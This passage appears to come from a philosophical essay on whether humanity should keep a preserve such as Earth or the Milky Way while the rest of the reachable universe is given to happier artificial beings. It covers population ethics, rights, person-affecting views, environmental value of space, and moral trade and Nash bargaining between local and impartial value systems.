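Shiller then assumes that we will be able to create artificial beings who live much better lives than ours with fewer resources. If so, Shiller argues, humanity should die out so that these beings can have the resources we would have used. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or people could have artificial children instead of biological ones. Nobody would need to use force or commit suicide, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller calls this "the good and decent thing" to do but does not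 insist that it is a duty, since people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have.

Shiller writes about the resources of one planet, but the argument applies equally to a galaxy. It also holds even if humans add to the world's diversity, because designed beings could differ from one another far more than humans do while using the same resources. If the human species does have some special value, a token number of people in small communities would preserve it. Baum and Owe make a related comparison with environmentalism. Someone who values ecosystems for their richness might prefer turning a desert into a forest to preserving the desert, and could take the same attitude to Earth.

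The argument's weak point is its assumption that we would lose little by going extinct. Someone who wants grandchildren, or who cares whether a language or a religion survives, would lose a great deal. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But a man can want his grandchildren to farm the family land without believing that his family is superior to anyone else's. And because Shiller rules out force, some people would presumably go on having human children and would need somewhere to live, so in practice they would have a preserve, though it might be no larger than a country.

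Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Many of us think that humans matter more than other animals because we are more rational, more sociable, deeper in our emotions or better at art. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that other beings could surpass us in all these ways, and that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the only threshold that mattered lay just below us. Views that ground rights in the capacity to deliberate are less threatening, because humans would keep their rights even though such beings would have at least equal ones. Humans would be displaced only if greater abilities brought greater claims.

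### Whether people may favour their own

Common morality lets people care more about their own lives and families than about strangers. Shulman and Bostrom note that many duty-based theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as forbidden. Governments likewise spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. Perhaps it is also permissible for humanity as a whole to favour itself in this way.

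Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. A more respectable principle would favour those who share our communities, whatever they are made of. But this would include digital minds who worked with us as advisers or assistants, and they might be closer to us than people on the other side of the world. The principle supports dividing the cosmos by distance better than it supports favouring humans on an Earth they share with digital minds, because the inhabitants of other galaxies would be strangers.

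Such a permission can justify even a small preserve only if it holds however many others would benefit from giving the preserve up. Letting people multiply their own interests by some factor would not be enough. On Arbital's estimate, each person now alive would have to count more than a million billion times to justify keeping the solar system. A parent may save her own child before two strangers, and perhaps before ten, but few people would defend a factor that large.

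Some philosophers deny that such permissions hold when enough is at stake. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill propose that one ought to choose "a near-best option" when the stakes are very high, doing so would not seriously violate anyone's rights, and the personal sacrifice is minor. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this extremely modest, since moderate duty-based theories allow even serious prohibitions to be overridden when enough is at stake. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen sees strong grounds for rejecting a bolder version, on which high stakes make permissions and prohibitions insignificant and one ought simply to do what is best.

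The modest version is a weak argument against a preserve the size of Earth, because losing one's life and everyone one knows is not a minor sacrifice. It seems to have more force against a preserve of 100 billion stars, most of which nobody would miss. But it requires only a near-best option, and sparing the Milky Way is very close to the best if value is measured as a fraction of the total. The principle's defenders would have to say whether they mean a fraction or an absolute amount. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* also makes a point that Shiller would welcome, which is that good people want to act well, not only to avoid breaking their duties. Even if we are permitted to keep a galaxy, we may have much better reasons to give most of it up.

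A permission to favour ourselves could also be temporary. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the philosopher Jeff Sebo's view that humanity should put itself first to some extent because our species is still at an early stage of its education and development. Sebo thinks we might have a duty to devote most of our resources to nonhumans once we could do so sustainably. A civilisation able to settle other galaxies would probably have reached that point.

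### What rights would protect

Rights give a firmer defence of the preserve than partiality does. Häggström compares populations, but the option with no preserve also kills about 8 billion people who have not agreed to die. On most theories of rights, the programmer may not kill them to create a larger population, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others. Refusing is then hardly an atrocity, even if it means that 10^45 happier beings never exist.

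This defence covers the places where people live and the things they own. Nobody lives around the other stars of the Milky Way or has an accepted claim to them, so an AI could convert nearly all of the galaxy without killing or dispossessing anyone, if it did not endanger Earth. Rights against being killed also protect only people who are alive, so keeping Earth for humans indefinitely would require adding a right to have children and leave them a home. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) mentions another reason philosophers have given for keeping valuable things, which is that replacing them with something better can be wrong in itself. That would apply to Earth's people, forests and cities, but it is much less plausible for a dead planet orbiting a distant star.

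One defence that could justify reserving a whole galaxy is that the 10^45 beings would never exist, so nobody could complain. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. If our duties are only to people who exist, we have no duty to fill the Milky Way with new people. Shulman and Bostrom object that this view would also leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which they expect most people to reject.

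Even if the principle were true, it would be an awkward basis for dividing the cosmos. It would let humans keep the Milky Way, but it would give nobody a reason to fill the outer region. If someone filled it anyway, the beings there would have claims like anyone else's. The argument against giving them the Milky Way's resources would then no longer apply, because it depended on their not existing.

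### Theories on which wellbeing does not simply add up

Frank Hong's *Group prioritarianism* looks for a theory that cares only about wellbeing and still leaves room for humans. Such a theory is hard to find. Suppose that the resources supporting one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much wellbeing. Replacing the human with them raises both total and average wellbeing. Even prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, would count this as an improvement, because the new beings are better off than the human and more numerous. If each replacement is an improvement, we should continue until no humans are left.

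Hong blocks this sequence by valuing the wellbeing of groups. On this view, an outcome is worth g(H) + g(S), where H is the total wellbeing of humans, S is the total wellbeing of super-beneficiaries, and g rises more and more slowly. Once super-beneficiaries have a great deal of wellbeing, a small gain for humans can matter more than a large gain for super-beneficiaries.

The human share depends on g. Suppose g is the square root, and super-beneficiaries turn resources into wellbeing k times as efficiently as humans do. If humans get x and super-beneficiaries get y, the best split is where one more unit of resources would do equal good on either side, so √k/(2√y) = 1/(2√x), which gives y = kx. Humans then get about 0.1% when k is 1,000 and 0.01% when k is 10,000, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's policy C.

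Häggström's numbers imply that k is at least 10^21. If g is the square root, humans would then get at most one part in 10^21, which is between one and a hundred stars on Ord's count of the reachable stars. The preserve would be exactly one galaxy only if k were about 20 billion. But if g is the natural logarithm, the best split is half and half whatever k is, and humans would get 10 billion galaxies. Hong leaves g open, so the theory can support almost any size of preserve.

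The result also depends on who belongs to which group. If everyone is in one group, the theory becomes ordinary utilitarianism, and if everyone is a group of their own, it becomes prioritarianism. Both theories favor replacing us. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help to explain large differences in wellbeing, and puts all super-beneficiaries in one. But Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were a million such groups, humans would get about a millionth of the resources under the logarithm instead of half. Hong also holds that outcomes containing different groups cannot be ranked. The theory therefore protects humans once super-beneficiaries exist, but gives no reason to create them or to fill the outer region with them.

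Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) challenges Häggström's claim that what happens elsewhere is irrelevant. On the saturation view, near-identical experiences add less and less value as they multiply, and the total value of each type has a ceiling. The value of one more galaxy of hedonium therefore depends on how much hedonium already exists.

In a toy version of the theory, sparing the Milky Way could be far better than converting it to hedonium. A type of experience has value x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of wellbeing of that type, measured so that x = 1 gives half the maximum value. Forethought suggests that reaching half might take on the order of 10^36 copies. On Häggström's figures, 20 billion galaxies of identical hedonium would bring x to about 2 × 10^19, and the last galaxy would add only about 2.5 × 10^-30 to the total value. A preserve with 10^24 humans would add about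 10^-12 if nothing like them existed elsewhere, which is about 4 × 10^17 times as much.

The result depends on the outer region containing only one kind of mind, which nobody who accepted the theory would allow. Forethought thinks that approaching the highest possible value might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life. At 10^36 copies of each, that would be 10^60 minds, but the outer region has room for only about 2 × 10^55. New kinds of mind would therefore still need space, and the Milky Way could hold 10^21 of those minds for each human it could otherwise hold. The theory gives a strong reason to reserve the Milky Way if the rest of the universe would be filled with identical hedonium, but little reason if the rest would be designed for variety.

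### An intuition on both sides

Häggström shares the intuition that the preserve is the better choice. He does not know what he would do in Bostrom's position, and admits he might even be won over by the fractional argument he condemns. He also doubts that there is an objective morality for an AI to discover. But he argues that someone who accepts the theory and keeps the galaxy should not also claim to take morality very seriously.

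People can respond to this by giving up either the intuition or the theory. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree over a similar choice. They agree that some common ethical principles may imply that humans deserve far less priority than they usually get, but one is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other would rather change the principles.

The intuition seems more reliable about a small preserve than about a large one. If humans kept only the Sun and a few thousand nearby stars, and the rest of the Milky Way became hedonium, much of the horror of Häggström's choice would be gone, because nobody would die or lose their home. The killing is probably what many people find intolerable, and a preserve far smaller than a galaxy would prevent it.

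## The case against optimising distant space

Someone persuaded by Häggström's argument would convert every galaxy, and Bostrom would spare one, so they agree on converting the other 20 billion. Several moral and political views conflict with that conclusion. Some imply only that there is no duty to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, which leaves people free to do it. Others imply that there is a reason to stop anyone from doing it, which is much harder to establish.

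### No duty to create happy beings

Narveson's slogan about making people happy, not making happy people, expresses a strict person-affecting view, on which we have duties only to people who exist. On this view, nothing is lost if all 20 billion galaxies stay untouched.

Shulman and Bostrom's objection, that we would then have no reason to limit climate change for future generations, depends on the fact that a large policy changes which people are born. It affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, a world that cut its emissions will contain different people from a world that did not. The people in the hotter world cannot complain that we made them worse off, because with lower emissions they would never have been born. If the cuts would make us any worse off, the strict view even gives us a reason not to make them.

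For the same reason, the view offers people in the preserve little protection. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the view would not forbid creating super-beneficiaries who harmed only a later generation of humans, if the decision to create them also changed which humans were born. Filling the outer region would take billions of years, so almost everyone it might harm would belong to a later generation.

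Milder person-affecting views differ widely in what they imply for the outer region. If existing people merely count for more than possible ones, the number of possible minds soon outweighs that priority, as it outweighs any modest preference for our own kind. On an asymmetric view, it is wrong to create lives not worth living, but we have no duty to create good ones. Leaving a galaxy empty is therefore not wrong, and filling it with blissful minds could not improve it but could make it worse if some of them turned out to suffer. Of all the person-affecting views, this one most clearly favours leaving the outer region empty. A variant requires only that happiness at least balance misery over the whole future, so people who accepted it would need to create good lives only until these made up for the bad ones.

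Even on the strict view, the galaxies might be useful. There are about two and a half reachable galaxies for each person now alive. If some of these people uploaded their minds to computers, ran them at ever higher speeds and lived long enough to use their share, making them happy might take much the same engineering as creating new happy people.

### Beings with stronger claims than ours

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues that we should not create "post-persons", beings who would rank above us morally as we rank above sheep. His evidence that such beings are possible is that we already recognise ranks of moral status, with none for rocks, some for sheep and more for persons. Reasoning can always improve, so it would be surprising if the ranks stopped at ours.

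Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve, and thinks we would suffer anyway. Many people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town. Agar adds "supreme opportunities", where sacrificing a lower being greatly benefits a higher one. Researchers use monkeys this way to study Parkinson's disease, and no monkey gets the expensive new treatment before human patients do. Post-persons might want human subjects for similar experiments, or they might want the matter in our bodies. But Agar argues that we have no duty to create post-persons, and that "we avoid creating their needs by avoiding creating them". Shulman and Bostrom note that one could argue the same way against creating super-beneficiaries, although the claims of super-beneficiaries would come from how much they gain and not from a higher rank.

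In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) doubts the comparison with monkeys. People often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, and morality might require them to compensate us generously. Douglas also imagines a world with all of today's sentient animals but no persons, and a godlike observer who must decide whether to add persons. Adding them would make the animals worse off, but it is far from clear that the observer should refuse. Another reply, *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), objects that the argument favours ordinary persons. Agar could admit this, since humans may have reasons to protect humans that a godlike observer lacks, but he would then have given up on persuading anyone impartial.

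Distance weakens Agar's argument in any case. Even at close to the speed of light, a ship has a total range of only 16.5 billion light-years, so it can return home only if it turns round before using half of that. Seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond the halfway point, and settlers who went there could never come back, nor could their descendants. However strong their claims, the beings there could not use the Milky Way. Agar's argument therefore gives people in the preserve a reason to keep the nearest 2.5 billion galaxies empty as a buffer, but little reason to care what happens beyond them.

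### The chain of generations

Many people care about the distant future without thinking of its value as a sum. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, traces this concern to attachments we already have. We love humanity and want it to survive, and much of our work would lose its point if nobody came after us. Valuing a language or a kind of music involves wanting it to last. Because our successors help to give our lives meaning, we have reason to do something for them in return. A woman who has spent thirty years restoring a cathedral organ can hope that people will still play it after she dies without believing that a trillion organs would be a trillion times better.

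Crocker (2021) quotes Scheffler's line that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should ...". Each generation needs somewhere to live, and people will need new homes when Earth stops being habitable, but they will never need 20 billion galaxies for this, nor do they need those galaxies to be empty. This attachment is a strong reason to want a preserve, but it is no particular reason to want either hedonium or wilderness beyond it.

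Crocker thinks we would care about our successors even if our causal connection to them were very unfamiliar. If so, digital minds who kept up human languages and music in Andromeda might count as successors, and people with Scheffler's attachments could want to settle distant galaxies with such minds. They would still have no reason to want hedonium, which preserves nothing that anyone now loves. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought describes a similar split between "humanity forever" views, on which a great future stays recognisably human in its values, and views on which it must be radically different. Moorhouse also mentions people who would be content if their own "neck of the woods" were as they wanted and nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere. They could accept an optimised outer region, unless they found hedonium repugnant.

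In her review of Scheffler's book, Greaves objects that he mostly describes what people already care about. On her account, future people matter, and reasonably decent people care about them because they recognise this. If Scheffler's reasons were self-interested, she would find it grotesque to dwell on them when the happiness of quadrillions was at stake. Her account does not fit every attachment, since a mother's love for her daughter does not come from recognising the daughter's impartial value. But her objection is hard to answer in the outer region, because nobody is attached to a galaxy they have never heard of. Scheffler allows beneficence some role, so even a weak reason to create happy lives there would have no competing attachment.

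### Leaving space as it is

Some writers want to protect lifeless places for their own sake. Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, argues that humans "ought to preserve projects of formed integrity, wherever found", meaning places to which natural forces have given a character and a history, such as Jupiter's constantly erupting moon Io. His rough test is whether a place deserves a proper name for what it is in itself. By that test, an army should not blow up a moon of Mars to try out its weapons unless it has an overriding reason. Rolston also warns against treating uninhabitable worlds as failures, since nobody condemns a rock for failing to be a tree, and people eventually learned to value Antarctica.

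Rolston allows exploration and even exploitation of space, and he thinks that many meteoroids and dust clouds have too little character to need protection. Deserving a name gives a place some weight, but other considerations can outweigh it. Rolston counts 25 worlds in the solar system that are more than 1,000 kilometres across. If other stars have similar numbers, the reachable universe contains at least 10^22 of them, and an optimiser that took planets apart to build solar collectors would destroy them all. But the optimiser might be able to satisfy Rolston while giving up little energy. Nearly all of a star's light misses its planets, so an optimiser that built only with dust and nameless rubble could perhaps collect most of the energy and leave the named worlds alone.

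*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan 2019) proposes a simpler rule, to develop one-eighth of the solar system and leave the rest. The main worry is that growth could exhaust resources quickly. If consumption doubles every 20 years, a civilisation using an eighth of what it has is only three doublings, or 60 years, from the limit. An eighth is still plenty, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known ore reserves. The rule would suit a preserve with a growing population, but the reason for it doesn't apply to the outer region, because nothing can spread faster than light. Even the fastest ships would take about 12 billion years to reach an eighth of the accessible volume, so a civilisation would have ample warning before it ran out of galaxies.

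The usual impartial reply is that nothing can go well or badly for a lifeless planet. Baum (2016) holds in *The Ethics of Outer Space* that only experience is valuable for its own sake, because only experience feels good. Baum also endorses Martyn Fogg's argument that humans are part of nature, which leaves no clear natural state to preserve. Persson finds it implausible, in *Ethics for an Uninhabited Planet*, that a lifeless Mars has moral standing. Mars might have some objective value of its own, but Persson thinks we could never know this and doubts that this value would oblige us to do anything.

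Baum's premise rules out Rolston's view from the start, but anyone who values beauty or knowledge apart from the experience of them can reject that premise. A stronger objection to Rolston is that refusing to touch any distant star system would mean ranking each lifeless one above 10^25 minds, on Arbital's estimate. There is a more modest case for delay. Baum wants people to learn what they can from untouched places before colonisation permanently ends billions of years of isolation. On Ord's figures, a million years of study would put only 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach.

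### Galaxies that belong to nobody

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks how we should treat those who want very different things from us. Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, and the essay is mainly about AI systems with unfamiliar values. But Carlsmith also imagines a human society like ours with one extra group, whose members want above all to make paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their back gardens. A total utilitarian would object that the same resources could produce more happiness, but that objection applies equally to stamp collecting. Liberals leave such people alone. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what others do with things that are properly theirs.

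Now suppose that the paperclip-makers are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and come to own most of the capital without cheating anybody. The rest of us keep secure homes with far more room than people have today, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but quite unlike an invasion. Distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense, so losing them to the paperclip-makers is more like losing a race to settle uninhabited land. We may compete for the land, but not with the kind of force that would be justified against people who came to kill us.

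Carlsmith therefore has no objection to filling a galaxy with joy, and would much prefer it to paperclips. He objects to anyone, utilitarians included, who would trample on other people to do it. In the outer region, his view would presumably let groups with different aims settle different galaxies. None of them could torture anyone there, even digital minds, because Carlsmith does not think that boundaries protect cruelty. His view also raises a problem for the proposals to divide the cosmos, because a treaty on Earth that dedicated 20 billion galaxies to impartial value would allocate something the signatories did not own, even if their bargain with one another was fair.

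A total utilitarian could accept boundaries on Earth and still doubt that boundaries should decide what happens in the outer region. Boundaries help people with different values live together, but as far as anyone knows, Andromeda has no inhabitants to protect. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that moral rules with exceptions for high enough stakes face a problem here, because the amount of pleasure at stake can soon pass any threshold. Someone who allows no exceptions has to accept, for example, that it would be wrong to steal one spacecraft from the paperclip-makers to save a million galaxies. Carlsmith also concedes that a society could respect minimal liberal norms and still end up with no love, joy or even consciousness. To prevent that, people who care about these things need enough power to sustain them.

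Giving each galaxy to whoever arrives first would also put Rolston's sympathisers at a disadvantage, because they would have to send ships to distant galaxies just to keep everyone else out.

### Residents who block new housing

*Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a web essay, compares people who want a smaller future to residents who fight new housing (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard"). Those residents worry about crowded parks and blocked views, and they are much better organised than the people who would have moved in. In the cosmic version, the residents are everyone now alive and the newcomers do not exist yet. These newcomers have even less influence than would-be tenants, who at least have property developers on their side. The essay assumes something like total utilitarianism. On that view, a smaller future could be a utopia for everybody in it and still waste most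 of the value that was possible.

Total utilitarianism also implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small and very happy one. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. The author suspects that many people recoil from it because they picture themselves in the small, happy world and do not want to lose it.

Self-interest probably wouldn't lead anyone to block the settlement of distant galaxies. One commenter replied that the Milky Way alone has enough stars to give every living person a solar system, so nobody needs Andromeda to stay empty in order to be rich. The commenter thought a conflict was more likely to be about taste, since some people might prefer an untouched universe to one full of joy. Their case would be weaker than that of someone who opposes a tower block next door, who would at least have to live in its shadow. People in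 the Milky Way will never see cities in a galaxy 10 billion light years away, because the light from those cities will never get here.

People who hold the strict person-affecting view can reply that nobody has to live somewhere worse because Andromeda is empty. The residents cannot make the same reply, because a family that cannot move into their town has to live somewhere worse and can complain about it. The comparison with housing assumes that possible people lose out if they never exist. Narveson's followers deny this, so the comparison gives them no new reason to change their minds.

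People who accept duties to future generations on Earth but see no reason to settle other galaxies are in a more awkward position. Their best explanation is probably that people will be living on Earth in 2200 almost whatever we do, and our choices affect how well they live, whereas in Andromeda we would be deciding whether anyone lives there at all.

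## Whether bargaining and moral trade lead to the division

A total utilitarian and a farmer who wants to keep his land in the family could agree to divide the cosmos without persuading each other, as long as they want different parts of it. Each could give up what matters less to them for what matters more. If such a deal is possible, supporters of a preserve do not have to win the arguments about replacing humans or creating happy beings.

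### Trade between moral views

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed their mind, but both think the deal makes the world better.

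Even people who flatly oppose each other can trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca is about to give 1,000 dollars to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher is about to give the same amount to a gun control charity. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, the two colleagues both give the money to Oxfam instead.

Ord calls a trade pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed if one party's gain is only personal. A farmer who wants the land only because it is his would be making a mixed trade with the total utilitarian. Someone who thinks the world is better with family farms would be making a pure trade, probably on similar terms.

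To analyse these deals, Ord scores every available option on each party's moral view. One option is the default, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, and it is what happens if the parties do not trade. Neither party will freely accept anything worse than the default, so a deal has to be at least as good as the default on both views. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view without being worse on the other, and a neutral onlooker would hope the parties choose one of those. There may be several, and Ord leaves the question of which one they would settle on to bargaining theory.

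Moral trade is rare in practice. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped thousands of voters look for people in other states to swap votes with, so that each vote would go where it did the most good. A website for cancelling out opposed political donations appeared before the 2012 election, but it closed before anyone could trade on it. Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Paul has to believe that Victoria is really giving the money, and also that she would not have given it anyway. Contracts and penalties can help assure him of the first but not the second.

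### Compromise instead of winner takes all

The gains can be largest when the alternative to a deal is a fight. Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve Earth's ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who would get rid of most wild habitats to end that suffering. The two sides race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will control everything within reach. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

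The animal welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some of every species, and perhaps add robot animals that do not suffer. If both sides thought this was 60% as good as victory, each would be certain of getting 60% of what it wants, instead of having an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

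This works because neither side needs total victory to get most of what it wants. Tomasik also describes cases where compromise gains nothing. Suppose one side wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and each side's values are linear in resources. If the paperclip side has a two-thirds chance of winning, and fighting uses up no resources, it will be indifferent between fighting and accepting two-thirds of the resources. A side with increasing returns would prefer to fight. If the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, an even chance of getting all the matter M has an expected value of M²/2, while half the matter for certain has a value of only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

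Saturating values make compromise much more attractive. Tomasik gives the example of a woman who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for anything more. Her chance of winning the whole cosmos is tiny, but a deal that includes her could give her nearly everything she wants. A total utilitarian isn't risk-averse in this way, but a deal is still possible because only one side has to want to reduce its risk. Insurance companies, for example, don't much mind gaining or losing a few million dollars, but they do good business with customers who are risk-averse.

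Gains from trade are larger when returns diminish faster. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies cooperation between agents who may never meet, gives an example in which two parties start with equal resources and can spend them on either party's aims. Both gain more from trade if value rises with the logarithm of resources than if it rises with the square root, because the logarithm flattens out faster.

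*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* applies the same idea to very rapid growth. Suppose two parties each own half of everything, and the total is about to grow a thousandfold. Settling for half would give a party 1,000 times what it has now, and successfully grabbing 90% would give it 1,800 times what it has now. On a logarithmic scale, the gains are 6.9 and 7.5. If a failed grab would leave the party with only its present resources, a party that values resources logarithmically should settle for half unless its chance of success is above 92%, while a total utilitarian would try for 90% at any chance above 56%. The prospect of 20 billion galaxies should therefore make people with saturating values much less willing to fight, but total utilitarians would have more to gain by fighting.

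### The Milky Way trade

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an example of moral trade that divides the cosmos. Most people in the example have common-sense moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians use all the other accessible galaxies as they think best. Each group gets a future that is nearly as good as possible on its own view.

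*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a possible common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They have ended war and restored the natural world. The Milky Way has about one star for each of them, so someone who thinks this future is close to the best possible has little reason to insist on getting Andromeda as well when bargaining.

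Forethought thinks the utilitarians might get nearly all the galaxies even if they were a small minority, because they could buy distant galaxies from people who hardly care about them. It compares the utilitarians to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns only a small part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have the money.

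The groups could make this deal long before anyone reached the galaxies. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, explains in a note that the groups would mostly be trading options and other claims to resources nobody had yet reached. Tomasik also thinks the cosmos would be easiest to divide before the first self-replicating spacecraft leave. Alternatively, he suggests, every spacecraft could carry the same agreed mixture of aims, so that nobody could cheat by settling more than their share.

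A deal need not divide space. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. The two groups could fill the same galaxies with beings who were both blissful and wise, and each might get much more of what it values than it would from half the galaxies. Moral trade favours a division by place only if the parties want different places, or if they want such different things that no mixture would satisfy them. Local human values and total utilitarianism seem to meet both conditions, because the farmer wants a particular valley, and using its matter efficiently for total utilitarian ends would destroy the farm.

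### A worked example

*Stratified Utopia* has a small model of the bargain in a footnote. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to the impartial side, and y its share of distant resources. The local side, meaning people with local human values, gets the rest. The two sides value the outcome as follows:

- Local side: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- Impartial side: x + 100y

The local side therefore cares 100 times as much about all the near resources as about all the distant ones, and the impartial side has the opposite priorities. If they don't agree, they split both regions equally, so x and y are both 0.5 and each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5.

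The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. For each possible deal, subtract what each side would get without one, and multiply the two gains together. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product, which here means the largest value of:

(local value − 50.5) × (impartial value − 50.5)

In this model, it gives the local side all the near resources and the impartial side all the distant ones. The two sides' values add up to 101 − 99x + 99y, which reaches its maximum of 200 when x = 0 and y = 1. Each side then gets 100. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so no other deal can have a larger product than this one, which has the largest total and splits it equally. Each side gains 49.5 and ends up with 99% of the most it could have had. The opposite division, with total utilitarians on Earth and farmers in distant galaxies,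 would give each side a value of 1.

Vanderschraaf (2023), in *Bargaining Theory*, distinguishes several ways to approach such problems. One is to list conditions that a solution should satisfy and find the solution that meets them, as Nash did to arrive at the product. Others are to work out what ideally rational bargainers would do, or how a society might settle into a convention. These approaches may lead to different solutions. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a well-known rival to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, and it produces the same division here.

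The weights of 100 are only illustrative. A total utilitarian would value the outer region at about 20 billion times the Milky Way, and using that figure for the impartial side does not change the result.

The outcome of a Nash bargain also wouldn't change if we multiplied all of one side's values by a million, because every product of the two sides' gains would grow by the same factor. This is one of Nash's conditions, and it bears on Häggström's complaint that a preserve means forgoing an astronomical number of happy lives. The impartial side can get better terms in a Nash bargain only by needing a deal less, not by pointing out how much is at stake in absolute terms. A total utilitarian may conclude that a Nash bargain is a poor guide to what is right, but we still have a reason to expect the other side to hold out for the Milky Way.

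The model is less realistic about the local side. It treats half the near resources as half as good as all of them, but saturating values gain less from the second half than from the first. Half the Milky Way has about 50 billion stars, or six for every person now alive. If that were enough for almost everything people wanted, the equal split that the model starts with would give them a good preserve before any bargaining. They could still enlarge it by trading their distant galaxies for the other half of the Milky Way, but most of the benefit from that trade would go to the impartial side.

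### If the local side also wants distant galaxies

Now suppose the local side gives the distant resources a weight of 100 instead of 1. Its value becomes 100(1 − x) + 100(1 − y), and an equal split is worth 100 to it. The impartial side still gets 50.5 without a deal.

The local side should still keep all the near resources, because the impartial side has so little use for them. With x = 0, the local side's gain is 100 − 100y and the impartial side's gain is 100y − 50.5. These always add up to 49.5, so their product is largest when both are 24.75, which happens at y = 0.7525. The impartial side then gets about 75% of the distant resources and the local side about 25%, or some 5 billion galaxies.

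Both sides still do better than they would without a deal, but neither gets close to everything it wants. The local side gets 124.75 out of a possible 200, or 62%, and the impartial side gets 75% of its maximum. In the original version, both got 99%.

The local side's weight of 100 on the outer region is spread over 20 billion galaxies. If the near region is the Milky Way, the local side values each distant galaxy at only one 20-billionth as much as its own. Someone who never thinks about other galaxies could have that attitude. The impartial side gets the whole outer region only if the local side's weight on it is no more than about 50, which is half its weight on the Milky Way. The neat division therefore requires people to be almost completely indifferent to each distant galaxy. Whether they would be depends on what they want, which can't be determined from the model.

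The terms may also depend on when the sides bargain. Forethought considers people whose personal wants saturate but who have another want that does not. If they bargain now, they might be content with a secure and comfortable life. Once they are very rich, they will already have that, and any further resources will go towards the want that does not saturate. The impartial side might therefore get better terms by making a deal early, while a comfortable life is still enough to satisfy its partners.

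The local side also has a reason to exaggerate how much it values the distant resources. Suppose its true weight on them is 1, but it convinces the impartial side that the weight is 100. It will get 5 billion extra galaxies, which are worth only 0.25 to it, while the impartial side will lose 24.75. It could then sell the galaxies back for something it wants more. Ord describes a similar problem with a man who starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord does not expect such tricks to make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they did, but the tricks could use up much of the benefit.

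### If there is no deal

The argument from trade can fail without the equal split, which is an assumption about power. Suppose that the impartial side would take everything if there were no deal. Its value at the disagreement point is then 101, the most it can get, and the local side's value is 0. Leaving the Milky Way to the local side would reduce the impartial side's value to 100 and give it nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain. The argument then gives people no preserve, even though they would have gained 100 from one.

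The same thing happens in reverse if the local side would take everything without a deal. Its value is then 101, and handing over the outer region would reduce that by 1. A common-sense majority that controlled the world could refuse to give up 20 billion galaxies it hardly wanted. Forethought warns that majority rule might have this effect, since a majority can ban things that it values little but a minority values highly.

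A minority might still have something other than galaxies to offer. Ord points out that small parties holding the balance of power often support a government's main bills in exchange for the one policy they care about most. A utilitarian party could vote for other parties' policies on taxes and schools for decades in return for a treaty on the outer region, and it might not have to concede much if hardly anyone else wanted the galaxies.

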